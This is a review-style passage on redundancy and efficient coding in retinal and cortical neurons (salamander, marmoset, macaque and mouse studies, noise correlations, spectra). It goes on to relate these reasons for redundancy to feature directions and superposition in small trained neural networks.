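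Raising the threshold can make neurons' outputs less correlated but more redundant, as it did in a model of several neurons with strongly correlated inputs and a fixed average firing rate. Noise also lowers the correlation, by destroying information. The high threshold still makes sense as efficient coding, but mostly for each cell taken alone. A noisy cell limited to few spikes conveys the most information by staying silent most of the time and occasionally firing hard. The median salamander cell conveyed 73 per cent of the information possible at its firing rate. In terms of Atick's formula, the threshold reduces the waste from unequal use of symbols more clearly than the waste from dependence between units.

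*Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports firing correlations consistent with the salamander result. In the models in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, most of the decorrelation happens one step earlier, at the threshold where bipolar cells pass their signals to ganglion cells.

How much the retina decorrelates its input also depends on the stimulus. White noise has almost no correlations, but ganglion cells with overlapping receptive fields respond to it similarly, so the retina adds correlation. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* reports that output correlations in mammalian retinas stayed moderate for stimuli ranging from white noise to natural movies. They changed much less than a model with fixed receptive fields predicted, largely because the cells adapted to more correlated stimuli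 with faster responses and a slightly stronger surround. This partly supports efficient coding, since the retina adjusts to the correlations in its input, but its output correlations don't approach zero.

### Less redundancy further along the auditory pathway

Barlow's hypothesis was about a series of relays, so redundancy should fall from one to the next. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues tested this in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway* by playing natural and modified birdsong to anaesthetised cats. They recorded 16 cells in the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, and 19 in the primary auditory cortex, two relays later. The information from cortical cells about short stretches of sound added up almost as if the cells were independent. Midbrain cells were much more redundant, though the difference was significant only in groups of more than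 ten cells.

The researchers didn't record the cells simultaneously, so they had to assume that random variation in one cell was independent of variation in the others. The cortical cells also conveyed only about a tenth as much information about the sound, and that alone can make cells look independent. If two cells carry the same Gaussian signal with independent noise, and the signal has ten times the variance of the noise, each cell conveys 1.73 bits and the fractional redundancy is 73 per cent. Adding enough noise to cut each cell's information to a tenth lowers the redundancy to 19 per cent, although both cells still respond to the same signal.

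Noise is probably not the whole explanation. When Chechik and colleagues used spike counts to identify which sound was playing, cortical cells conveyed half as much information as midbrain cells and were still less redundant.

### A tenfold code in the salamander

Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured fractional redundancy in 1,838 pairs of salamander ganglion cells while showing the retinas 12 natural film clips. Most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together. But some nearby pairs reached 50 per cent redundancy, and some cells 500 micrometres apart were redundant, although most receptive-field centres have a radius of only about 100 micrometres.

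Small overlaps add up when a cell has many neighbours. Puchalla and colleagues estimated from the density of cells in the retina that a typical cell shares more than 5 per cent redundancy with each of about 114 others. They added these overlaps and concluded that the population represents an average cell's information about 11 times over, or 6 times if only pairs above 10 per cent are counted.

The step from pairs to populations needs an assumption about how the overlaps combine. Suppose each cell conveys I bits and every pair has a redundancy of 10 per cent. Puchalla and colleagues assume that the overlaps are spread evenly, so a new cell adds its own I bits minus a tenth of what the group already conveys:

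Iₙ₊₁ = I + 0.9 Iₙ

The total levels off at 10I, so 100 cells convey as much as 10 independent ones. If all 100 cells instead repeated the same tenth of their information, every pair would still have a redundancy of 10 per cent, but the group would convey as much as 90 independent cells. Measurements of pairs can't distinguish these two cases, so the tenfold figure is an estimate that assumes the first.

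More direct evidence also suggests that the salamander's population code is redundant. When retinas were shown a moving bar, several groups of ganglion cells with no members in common could each encode the bar's path with high precision. The redundancy is therefore unlikely to be small, even if its exact size is uncertain.

How much overlap an efficient code should have is easier to judge for a single *mosaic*, the set of ganglion cells of one type that covers the retina. In the guinea pig mosaics of *Design of a neuronal array* (2008), three or four cells cover every point. A model mosaic conveyed the most information about natural images with about the same overlap as the real retina. When the images were white noise, the least overlap was best. Larger receptive fields improve each cell's signal relative to its noise, but they also make neighbouring cells repeat one another. The correlations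 in natural images shift the best balance towards larger fields.

In *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina*, Doi, Gauthier and colleagues compared three pieces of macaque retina with an optimal code. They measured the strength of the connection from each cone (a light receptor for daylight vision) to each ganglion cell of the four most common types. They then calculated the linear code that would convey the most information with the same number of cells, response variance and total squared connection strength. About 29 per cent of a real ganglion cell's information was also available from other cells of its type, compared with 26 per cent in the optimal code and 87 per cent among the cones. The retina therefore removed most of the redundancy in its input, leaving close to the optimal amount. It conveyed about 80 per cent as much information as the optimal code.

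These percentages come from a linear model with assumed noise levels, not directly from spikes. Changing the assumed signal-to-noise ratios by ten decibels in either direction made little difference. The percentages also concern cells of one type, whereas Puchalla and colleagues added up overlaps across all types, so both results can be right.

### Feature directions in a retina

The macaque data also include the strengths of each cone's connections to all the ganglion cells, which are measured more rarely than redundancy. Doi and colleagues call the list of one cone's connection strengths its *projective field*. If each cone's signal counts as a feature, its projective field is that feature's direction, one column of W. Efficient coding determines the inner products of the projective fields, which are the entries of WᵀW, but not the receptive fields, so Doi and colleagues compared the inner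 products with the theory's predictions.

The inner products were large and positive for neighbouring cones, negative but smaller in magnitude for cones somewhat farther apart, and close to zero for distant cones. The averages at each distance agreed with the optimal code, although individual pairs of cones varied much more than the theory predicted. In terms of feature geometry, the retina clusters the features that are most strongly correlated in natural images and slightly spreads apart the features of cones that are somewhat farther from each other.

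This tests the angles themselves, which correlations between ganglion cells can't do. It agrees with the two-feature calculation in which a limit on connection strength, or noise in the input, makes correlated features cluster even in an efficient code. Doi and colleagues' model has both conditions, and they point out that its best code is never a whitening code. However, the agreement is between averages in a linear description of the retina, and real ganglion cells are not linear.

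### Natural gaze shifts in the marmoset

An animal's retina rarely receives a still image, because the eyes keep jumping from one point to another and drifting in between. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis and colleagues reproduced this movement by shifting photographs along gaze paths from marmosets (small monkeys). They projected the resulting videos onto isolated retinas from three marmosets, repeating each test video 30 to 35 times to average out random variation before calculating correlations.

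The recordings covered four types of ganglion cell. Parasol and midget cells each come in an ON type, which responds to brightening, and an OFF type, which responds to darkening. ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the light at the corresponding points of the image, so the retina had hardly decorrelated them. OFF midget cells in the same retina were strongly decorrelated, as the classical theory predicts, and neighbours often fired during different fixations. OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between.

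Redundancy followed the same order. It could exceed 20 per cent between nearby parasol cells, while pairs of OFF midget cells often had none. All four types had little redundancy under white noise, so redundancy depended on the natural video as well as the cells.

The correlated cells are probably not averaging away noise, as an efficient code should when noise is high. The stimuli were well above the detection threshold, and the responses were reliable, since the variance of a cell's spike count during a single fixation was generally smaller than its mean. Stronger evidence is that ON parasol cells were the most correlated of the four types and also the most reliable under natural video. If redundancy compensated for each type's noise, the noisiest cells should have been the most redundant.

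Recordings of pairs within a cell type can't rule out one version of the noise explanation, that parasol cells help to correct noise in midget cells. The two types may share some of that noise. Karamanlis and colleagues doubt this explanation because the two types feed different pathways and their signals travel at different speeds. The argument from reliability also doesn't exclude codes that are redundant for other reasons, such as a penalty on connections.

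#### How non-linear pooling makes cells fire together

A ganglion cell pools signals from smaller *subunits*, which probably correspond to bipolar cells. In many ganglion cells, each subunit passes on positive signals and largely blocks negative ones. Suppose a patch of texture brightens one subunit by 1 and darkens another by 1. A linear ON cell adds +1 and −1 and doesn't respond. A cell whose subunits block negative signals responds with 1, and would respond just as strongly if the light and dark parts changed places, so it is sensitive to fine contrast regardless of the arrangement.

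When the eye lands on a textured region, many neighbouring cells receive this kind of contrast at once and fire together. OFF cells also fire, because the dark parts drive their subunits. This explains why ON and OFF parasol cells were positively correlated even though they prefer opposite changes in light.

To test the explanation, Karamanlis and colleagues built a model with subunits and compared it with one that pools light linearly. For parasol cells, most of the correlation came from the fixations on which the two models disagreed most. Those fixations also produced the positive correlations between ON and OFF parasol cells. For OFF midget cells, which pool more linearly, the correlation was not concentrated in those fixations. With a realistic surround, the linear model predicted the *overall* level of correlation about as well as the subunit model. So non-linear pooling is needed mainly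 to explain when cells fire together, and the surround still limits how correlated their firing is overall.

The salamander threshold decorrelated cells, whereas this non-linearity correlates them, probably because it acts at a different stage. A threshold applied after a cell sums its inputs can only weaken the correlation between two Gaussian signals. Blocking negative values before the sum turns local contrast into a signal that neighbouring cells share. Natural gaze shifts produce plenty of this contrast, but Gaussian flicker lacks the edges and textures that create it, so an experiment that used flicker could easily miss the effect.

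Mouse retinas gave much the same result. Of four types of alpha ganglion cell, only the sustained OFF cells were strongly decorrelated. Transient OFF cells, the most correlated type, were again much more reliable than sustained OFF cells. Across the eight cell types in the two species, those with stronger non-linearities tended to decorrelate less, although eight is a small sample.

### Signal correlation, noise correlation and the sign rule

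Some pairs of cells in cortex are also redundant. Puchalla and colleagues cite redundancy values of up to about 50 per cent in the macaque's primary visual cortex, and an average of 20 per cent of the joint information for nearby cells in the whisker area of rat cortex. But much of the debate about cortex has concerned *noise correlation*, which measures whether two cells deviate from their average responses together when the same stimulus is repeated. Efficient coding's decorrelation prediction is mainly about *signal correlation*, which measures how similarly the cells' average responses change across stimuli.

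Noise correlation can help or harm a code. Suppose the average responses of two neurons both rise by 1 when a stimulus increases slightly, and each has noise of variance 1 with correlation ρ. The precision with which a linear readout can detect the change (the linear Fisher information) is

2/(1 + ρ)

With independent noise this is 2. It falls to 1.33 at ρ = 0.5, because the shared noise looks like a change in the stimulus. It rises to 4 at ρ = −0.5, because adding the responses cancels much of the noise. If a change in the stimulus raises one neuron's response and lowers the other's, the effect of ρ reverses.

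This is the *sign rule*, by which noise correlations improve a code when they have the opposite sign to signal correlations. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, proved that noise correlations improve the code of a population of any size if every pair of neurons follows the rule. Noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlations are harmful when they are small, but large ones can help. If the second neuron's average response in the example rises by only 0.5, independent noise gives a precision of 1.25, a noise correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1, and one of 0.9 raises it to 1.84. The correlation of 0.9 helps because subtracting one response from the other removes most of the noise but leaves some of the signal.

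Real retinas can reach this regime. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, recorded neighbouring cells of one type in a rat retina. The cells' noise correlations were positive whatever the stimulus. With a flickering checkerboard, they generally reduced the information the cells carried about the stimulus, as the sign rule predicts. When the same retina was shown moving discs, the signal correlations were also positive and similar in size to the noise correlations, and the noise correlations increased the information.

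(Signal correlations compare units, so even a complete table of them doesn't give the angles between features.)

How large noise correlations are in cortex matters a great deal for large populations. If n identical neurons all have noise correlation ρ, they are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand neurons are worth about 10. At ρ = 0.01 they are worth about 91. Earlier reports from cortex often gave averages of 0.1 to 0.2 for nearby neurons, but in 2010 Ecker and colleagues reported an average of only about 0.01 in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques, even for neighbours with similar tuning. Unstable electrodes, mistakes in assigning spikes to cells and uncontrolled changes in the animal's state can all inflate the estimate. The same group later found larger correlations in anaesthetised monkeys, mostly because of fluctuations that the whole population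 shared. Some of the disagreement was therefore about the state of the brain and not about its wiring.

The title of the 2010 paper, *Decorrelated Neuronal Firing in Cortical Microcircuits*, can mislead readers who know Barlow's work, because neurons with independent noise can still respond to the same features and be highly redundant. The formula also assumes identical neurons. Hu and colleagues note that its upper limit on information needn't apply to neurons with varied tuning.

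### The spectrum of visual cortex

Pairwise correlations give little information about the overall shape of a population's activity. Stringer and colleagues measured that shape in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), using recordings of about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice. They showed the mice 2,800 natural images twice each and kept only the variation in responses that repeated, which removes most of the noise. The variance of the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n.

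A fully whitened code would have a flat spectrum. If 2,800 components followed 1/n exactly, the first ten would hold about 34 per cent of the variance, compared with less than 0.4 per cent under whitening. The variance also isn't confined to a few components, as it would be in an extremely redundant code. The images have unequal spectra too, but the power law persisted when Stringer and colleagues removed the images' spatial correlations, so it didn't simply come from the images. They explained it as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness.

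The spectrum alone doesn't determine whether features cluster. Two independent features with perpendicular directions and variances of 1.5 and 0.5 produce components with those same variances, but so do two independent features that each have variance 1 and point 60 degrees apart. Working out the angles from a spectrum requires knowing what the features are and how they vary.

### Redundancy without a known purpose

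Wiring alone can make the retina's code redundant. When Puchalla and colleagues showed salamander retinas a flickering checkerboard with almost uncorrelated squares instead of the natural films, the estimated overrepresentation fell only from 11.0 to 10.8, so most of the salamander's redundancy must come from cells that sample the same places. But in the marmoset, white noise left the four cell types with little redundancy. A figure for "the redundancy of the retina" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the species, cell type and stimulus.

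Redundancy close to the theoretical optimum may have arisen for reasons other than efficiency. Doi and colleagues simulated a developing retina with three simple rules. Cells of one type kept the same response variance, each cone kept a fixed total strength of connection to each type, and long-distance connections couldn't form. None of the rules involves information, yet the simulated retina reached 82 per cent of the maximum information and had a redundancy of 26 per cent, close to the values in the macaque. Evolution might have favoured such rules because they produce an efficient code, or for some unrelated reason.

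Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that joint firing helps the brain recognise features such as local contrast, which can look the same as a change in brightness in a single cell's response. Puchalla and colleagues allow that retinal redundancy may have no benefit. Recording more redundant pairs won't settle whether it does. A better test would change how cells fire together without changing each cell's own responses, and then measure whether the animal sees worse.

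## Why redundancy may be worth keeping, and what each reason predicts for networks

Averaging out noise is the standard explanation for redundant neurons, but some retinas look more redundant than that explanation requires. Theorists have therefore proposed other benefits, most of which concern whether later neurons can count how often a message occurs, learn from it or respond to it in time. A trained network may face similar demands, since each layer is useful only if the next one can use its output.

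### Counting events and telling them apart

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew his earlier emphasis on compression. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Cortex can't add information about the image that the optic nerves didn't deliver, so if its capacity is larger, its redundancy must be larger too. Barlow had hoped that most cortical neurons hardly ever fired, which would have kept the capacity low, but recordings from unanaesthetised animals raised the estimates of their firing rates.

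He also came to think that compressed codes would be bad for learning. An animal that learns which sounds predict food needs to know how often each sound occurs. Ten binary units are enough to give each of 1,000 events its own pattern, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. But in a simple model that Barlow developed with Gardner-Medwin, counting n events reliably took about n units. (Adding modifiable connections between units reduced the number, though it stayed far above log₂ n.)

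For example, suppose event A activates unit 1, event B activates unit 2, and event C activates both. If each unit has fired ten times, there may have been ten Cs, or ten As and ten Bs, or some mixture. A third unit that fires only for C would be completely redundant, since its activity follows from the other two, but adding its count would show how often each event occurred.

Barlow concluded that a code should make redundancy explicit instead of removing it. Of Atick's two kinds of waste, unequal use is explicit, because it can be seen by watching one unit at a time, while dependence between units is hidden. Barlow's two-fibre relay from 1961 can illustrate the difference. If capacity is taken to be 2 bits, the relay's input and output both waste 1.03 bits per time slot, so the relay removes no waste. But 0.23 bits of the input's waste are hidden, compared with almost none of the output's.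 Multiplying the output fibres' separate firing rates gives an estimate that they fire together in 1.1 per cent of slots, close to the true figure of 1 per cent. The same calculation for the input fibres gives 2.1 per cent, but the true figure is 10 per cent.

Barlow argued that inputs the brain must tell apart should activate few of the same units, but that overlap is "perfectly allowable" when an action learned for one input also suits the other. If each input contains a single feature, the overlap between two inputs is the inner product of their feature directions. So features that require different responses should be close to perpendicular, while those that require the same response may cluster.

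The argument supports low overlap more directly than redundancy. Barlow pointed out that negative correlations between units would reduce overlap and improve counting, even though they are statistical structure and so increase redundancy. He doubted that a measure based on entropy was the right one. The neuron numbers are even weaker evidence, because cortex may need its extra neurons for computations that have little to do with counting.

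### Groups of patterns that correct errors

Before a brain can count events, it has to know which patterns of activity are the same event. Any one place in an image affects about 200 ganglion cells, and 200 cells have about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns of firing and silence in a 20-millisecond window. Most of these never occur in a lifetime. Berry and Tkačik (2020), in *Clustering of Neural Activity*, propose that correlations between cells sort the patterns into a much smaller number of groups, each of which serves as a codeword. (They also call these groups clusters, but the groups consist of activity patterns, not feature directions.)

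They fitted a statistical model to retinal recordings and used it to assign each firing pattern to a codeword. When the same natural film was played repeatedly, the cells' exact firing at a given moment varied a lot, but the codeword was nearly always the same. A typical codeword had an active set of about 15 of the 150 cells. At least four of those had to fire, and every cell outside the set had to stay silent. A few missing spikes therefore didn't change the codeword, so the codewords corrected errors much as the basins in Tkačik and colleagues' model networks did.

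A later circuit could also learn these codewords without labels. Berry and Tkačik fed recorded retinal activity to a simulated layer of competing readout neurons that strengthened their active connections. Individual neurons began responding to particular codewords after receiving only about 1 per cent of the data. With twice as many readout neurons as codewords, the layer learned every codeword. On this view, redundancy makes the retina's code less efficient but easy for the rest of the brain to learn.

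A circuit that used only the codeword would get about a quarter of the information in the cells' activity. The theory also doesn't explain the amount of redundancy. The measured correlations were about three times as strong as the codewords needed. Berry and Tkačik interpret the excess as robustness, but it could equally be a side effect of wiring. They acknowledge that direct evidence for codewords is missing in most brain areas.

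Error correction doesn't require features to cluster. Suppose three units copy one binary feature, each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a readout takes the majority. The error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. Three other units can encode a second feature the same way. The units within each group are highly redundant, but the two feature directions are perpendicular. Noise leads to clustering only when features have to share limited room or power. When they have enough of both, codewords with different meanings should be as far apart as possible.

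### Correlations that help the next neuron respond

Correlations between neurons can reduce the information in one population while helping to deliver that information to another. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews recordings from mouse cortex in which this seems to happen. The mice had to make perceptual decisions, such as where a sound came from. Researchers removed the noise correlations by shuffling each neuron's responses among trials with the same stimulus, and a decoder then identified the stimulus more accurately. The correlations had therefore reduced the information about the stimulus, yet they were stronger on trials when the mice chose correctly.

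One explanation comes from a model of single-trial choices. The mice were more likely to act on the stimulus that their neurons indicated when the neurons' responses were more correlated. Koren and Panzeri attribute this to the short time over which a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron fires only when two inputs arrive in the same brief window, and changing the stimulus raises each input's probability of firing from 10 to 20 per cent. If the inputs are independent, the neuron's probability of firing rises by 3 percentage points, from 1 to 4 per cent. If they have a noise correlation of 0.1, it rises by 3.7 points, from 1.9 to 5.6 per cent. But very strong correlations would make the inputs copies of each other. In a biophysical model that Koren and Panzeri describe, the neuron transmitted the most information at moderate correlations, roughly as strong as those in cortex.

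The link with correct choices is observational, so something else, such as the animal's alertness, could have raised both the correlations and the accuracy. The link also isn't universal. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, start from the observation that improvements in perception often go with lower correlated variability in sensory cortex. Koren and Panzeri suggest that correlations are weak in sensory areas, which protects information, and strong in decision areas, which helps transmit it. That fits some of the data, but Koren, Lochmann and colleagues (2016), in *Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance*, found that correct responses in monkeys went with higher correlations in visual cortex.

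As the sign rule implies, positive noise correlations can also increase information. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (Azeredo da Silveira and Berry, 2013) models two pools of neurons that prefer different stimuli. For 90 independent neurons that each fire with probability 0.6 for the preferred stimulus and 0.4 for the other, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 0.5 per cent. Correlations of 0.01 within the pools and 0.03 between them reduce it to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, while swapping those two values raises it to about 4 per cent. Even weak correlations can therefore change the error rate enormously, but the benefit comes from which neurons share noise and has little to do with redundancy.

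Evidence from very large neural populations also complicates the idea that correlations cause a fixed loss of information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* reports that, in mouse primary visual cortex, information about small changes in orientation grows with population size without an upper bound. Correlations can still reduce this information, but they don't seem to cap it.

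This argument is hard to apply to artificial networks. Most have no random noise when in use, so they have no noise correlations, and their units don't depend on inputs arriving within a few milliseconds. The nearest equivalent is a threshold. If a unit in the next layer responds only when its total input is high enough, two features with similar directions can together push it over the threshold. But training can also adjust the unit's weights and threshold, so the features' directions don't have to change.

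### Smooth codes

Stringer and colleagues explained the roughly 1/n spectrum of mouse visual cortex as a limit set by smoothness, meaning that a small change in the stimulus produces a small change in the response. A flatter spectrum would spread activity over more dimensions, but too much variance in the later components would let tiny details of the image dominate the response.

The limit is easy to derive when the stimulus is a single angle. Write the population's response as a sum of waves, with variance k^(−α) at frequency k. Taking the rate of change multiplies each wave's amplitude by k and its variance by k², so the total variance of the rate of change is proportional to

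Σ k^(2−α)

This is finite only if α is greater than 3. If the stimulus varies in d dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The condition becomes

α > 1 + 2/d

For natural images d is large, so the limit is close to 1. The theory also predicts steeper spectra for simpler stimuli, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in further recordings.

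Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, developed new estimators for noisy recordings and used them to revise the spectrum measured in mouse visual cortex. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* summarises their result as an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. The smoothness limit concerns the later components, and 1.2 satisfies it for any stimulus set with more than ten dimensions, so the code can still be smooth. But an exponent of 1.2 leaves some room, which weakens the claim that the code is as high-dimensional as smoothness allows.

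Artificial networks provide some support. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaque visual cortex, although from only 166 neurons. It also reports that more robust networks match that spectrum better. A network is robust in this sense if small changes to an image don't change its output much, so robustness is a reasonable stand-in for smoothness.

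Smoothness favours similar directions for neighbouring values of an ordered feature and widely separated directions for distant values, even though a spectrum can't determine the angles between features. If the months of the year are evenly spaced around a circle, for example, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.87, while January and July point in opposite directions. A code with a perpendicular direction for every month would make the step from January to February as large as the step from January to July. Smoothness makes no prediction about two features with no natural order, such as "written in French" and "mentions a dog".

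### Learning many tasks from few examples

Barlow allowed the representations of two inputs to overlap when the same learned response suits both. Interference is useful in such cases because a readout that has learned to respond to one feature also responds in part to its neighbours, and so generalises to them. In tasks where the neighbours need a different response, this generalisation is a mistake.

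Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) worked out the best geometry of neural activity for many possible tasks in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. The stimuli depend on a few hidden variables, such as the size and position of a shape. Each task divides their space into two halves with a flat boundary, and a simple linear readout learns the division from a limited number of labelled examples. The readout's direction runs from the average activity for one answer to the average for the other.

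The readout's average error across tasks depends on four properties of the activity. It falls when the activity varies more with the hidden variables, when different variables have perpendicular directions with equal variance, when noise lies outside those directions, and when the activity occupies more dimensions. The first and last of these matter most when there are few examples. With many examples, the remaining error comes from variables whose directions overlap with one another or with noise.

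The best code gives independent variables perpendicular directions. It compresses the less informative variables when later tasks come with few examples and expands them when examples are plentiful. For two positively correlated features, the less informative variable is their difference. With enough examples, the code approaches whitening, which puts the features' directions more than 90 degrees apart. The directions are perpendicular if the code keeps the original ratio of variances between the sum and the difference, and they cluster if it compresses the difference relative to the sum. This theory therefore favours redundancy only when examples are scarce.

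The formula predicted readout errors well in trained and untrained networks and in recordings from the macaque visual system. That supports the account of how geometry affects this readout, but not the idea that brains or networks have the best geometry. The optimum also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every way of dividing the hidden variables is equally likely, whereas real tasks group some things together far more often than others. The second is that the readout is simple. A more flexible readout could undo unequal stretching of the axes, which would make the exact angles less important.

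### Dropout and units with several meanings

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) apply ideas about efficient codes to artificial networks. They study *polysemantic* units, which are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. They argue that we should expect such units in a code that uses its capacity well.

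For independent features that are each absent with probability q, they calculate that an ideal code needs

(1 − q) + [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]/H

units per feature, where H is the number of bits in one unit's value. With q = 0.9 and 16-bit values, 100 features need only about 13 units. The formula matched the small trained networks of Elhage and colleagues fairly well, except where a network had settled on a robust but less compact arrangement. Because the features are independent, the formula concerns how many features fit into a layer and has no bearing on whether related ones should be neighbours.

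Marshall and Kirchner's account of redundancy starts from *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random fraction D of a layer's units at each step. If the code has no redundancy, each layer with dropout loses another fraction D of what is left, so after L layers the capacity falls from C to

C(1 − D)^L

If each layer can correct the previous layer's errors, a capacity of about C(1 − D) survives however many layers there are. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, that is 80 per cent of the original capacity, compared with 11 per cent without error correction. In a small experiment, a network trained with dropout learned to preserve information through its layers.

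They also trained image networks with different amounts of dropout. More dropout generally produced steeper spectra, with most of the variance in fewer components. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, the exponent was already close to 1. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the noise and the code changed with it. But they measured spectra, not feature directions.

The two-feature model can be used to calculate the missing angle. For a linear code whose units have equal variance, a dropout rate of D limits reconstruction exactly as much as independent noise with a signal-to-noise ratio of (1 − D)/D in each unit. With two units and a feature correlation of 0.6, the directions that minimise squared error are 104° apart at 20 per cent dropout, 84° apart at 50 per cent and identical at 67 per cent. Wider layers would need more dropout to produce the same clustering.

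Marshall and Kirchner also examined GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its spectrum fell more slowly than 1/n at every depth, which they took as a sign that its code isn't smooth. That conclusion is shaky because their method fits the exponent to components 10 to 50, while smoothness depends on how the spectrum behaves at much later components. Text also consists of separate words or pieces of words, so it isn't obvious what would count as a small change in input.

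Under their theory, even an ideally efficient code may be almost impossible to read. They describe a network that learns a standard cryptographic function and keeps only the bits that its output requires. Recovering the input from that code would mean solving a problem for which no fast method is known. A representation may therefore need a little redundancy for later layers, or researchers, to use it.

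### Predictions for feature directions

The table turns each argument into a prediction about a trained network. "Related" features are positively correlated unless the row gives another meaning. The rows on weight decay and limited room come from the mathematics of the two-feature model. (*Weight decay* is a training penalty on large weights.)

| Reason for redundancy | Counterpart in a network | Prediction | What would refute it | Weakest part of the comparison |
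|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little room for every feature | Interference in a bottleneck | Related features cluster, and separate as the layer widens | Angles don't depend on feature correlations or width | Interference depends on the directions themselves, unlike noise |
| Noisy units | Dropout or low-precision arithmetic | Related features cluster under heavy noise and spread under light noise | More dropout never reduces the angles | Most networks use dropout only in training, if at all |
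| Costly connections | Weight decay | Related features cluster more as the penalty grows | A stronger penalty never reduces the angles | The penalty usually applies to readout weights as well |
| Counting and telling apart | Different responses in the next layer | Features with different uses spread; those with the same use may cluster | Features with different uses stay clustered despite ample room | Networks have no clear need to count events |
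| Learnable codewords | A later layer that learns without labels | Features cluster within a codeword and spread between codewords | Codewords don't make later learning any faster | Layers usually train together, using error signals |
| Coincident input | A threshold in the next layer | Features that drive the same unit cluster | Removing the threshold doesn't change the angles | Networks have no equivalent of spike timing |
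| Smoothness | Robustness to small input changes | Neighbouring values of an ordered feature cluster | Training for robustness doesn't bring neighbours closer | Small changes are hard to define for text |
| Generalisation | Number of examples per new task | Related features cluster with few examples and spread with many | Angles don't depend on the number of examples | Real tasks aren't random, and readouts vary |

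Weight decay and interference are the closest matches because they take almost the same form in artificial networks as in the equations. Low-precision arithmetic is a poorer match. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, rounds each value by at most about 0.4 per cent, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 60,000 per unit. At that ratio the model predicts that features spread out, so ordinary rounding error is unlikely to cause clustering.

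Hardly any of these reasons began as predictions about network features. Berry and Tkačik proposed learnability to explain redundancy that others had already measured, and Marshall and Kirchner tested their formula for units per feature on published results. Stringer and colleagues derived and tested a new prediction about simpler stimuli. Wakhloo and colleagues predict that task-related activity will occupy more dimensions as an animal learns, and Koren and Panzeri expect that models built to transmit information as well as encode it will develop stronger correlations. But these last three predictions concern spectra, dimensions and correlations between units. Researchers already knew that language models place related features close together, so that doesn't count as a successful prediction for any row of the table.

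Experiments that change one condition at a time would be more informative, especially where the explanations disagree. Suppose two features are strongly correlated but the next layer must respond to them in opposite ways. Limited room favours clustering them, but they are easier to tell apart when spread out, so widening the layer that represents them should separate them. If the two features instead require the same response, Barlow's account gives no reason to expect widening to separate them, whereas the noise explanation still predicts a wider angle.

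## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

These predictions are hard to test in a large language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. In a small network trained on made-up data, the experimenter chooses the features and how often they occur together. After training, the feature directions are the columns of W.

### Independent features

Elhage and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Their network squeezes n features into m units and then tries to recover them:

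f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The network uses the same weights to write features into the layer and to read them out (the weights are *tied*), so every readout direction equals its feature direction. The bias b has one adjustable number per feature. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's *importance*, which the experimenter sets.

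Without the ReLU, the network stored only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were usually present. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them than it had units, starting with the less important ones.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent features and a single unit. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The unit stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, so the two features have opposite directions. h is 1 if only the first feature is present and −1 if only the second is. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) therefore recover both features exactly, unless both are present and cancel. At p = 0.05 the total squared error is 2p², or 0.005. Storing only one feature and using the average for the other gives an error of 0.0475, as does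 the best linear decoder of the difference. Sharing the unit therefore reduces the error only if the decoder is non-linear and the features seldom occur together.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 units, training sorted the features into small groups. Each group had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and the directions within it formed a regular shape that depended on the sparsity:

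| Shape | Features | Units | Cosines between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Most of these cosines are negative because, with a ReLU, negative interference on an absent feature doesn't increase the loss. Neighbours in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31 even though the features are independent, so a cosine of that size is not enough to show that two features are related.

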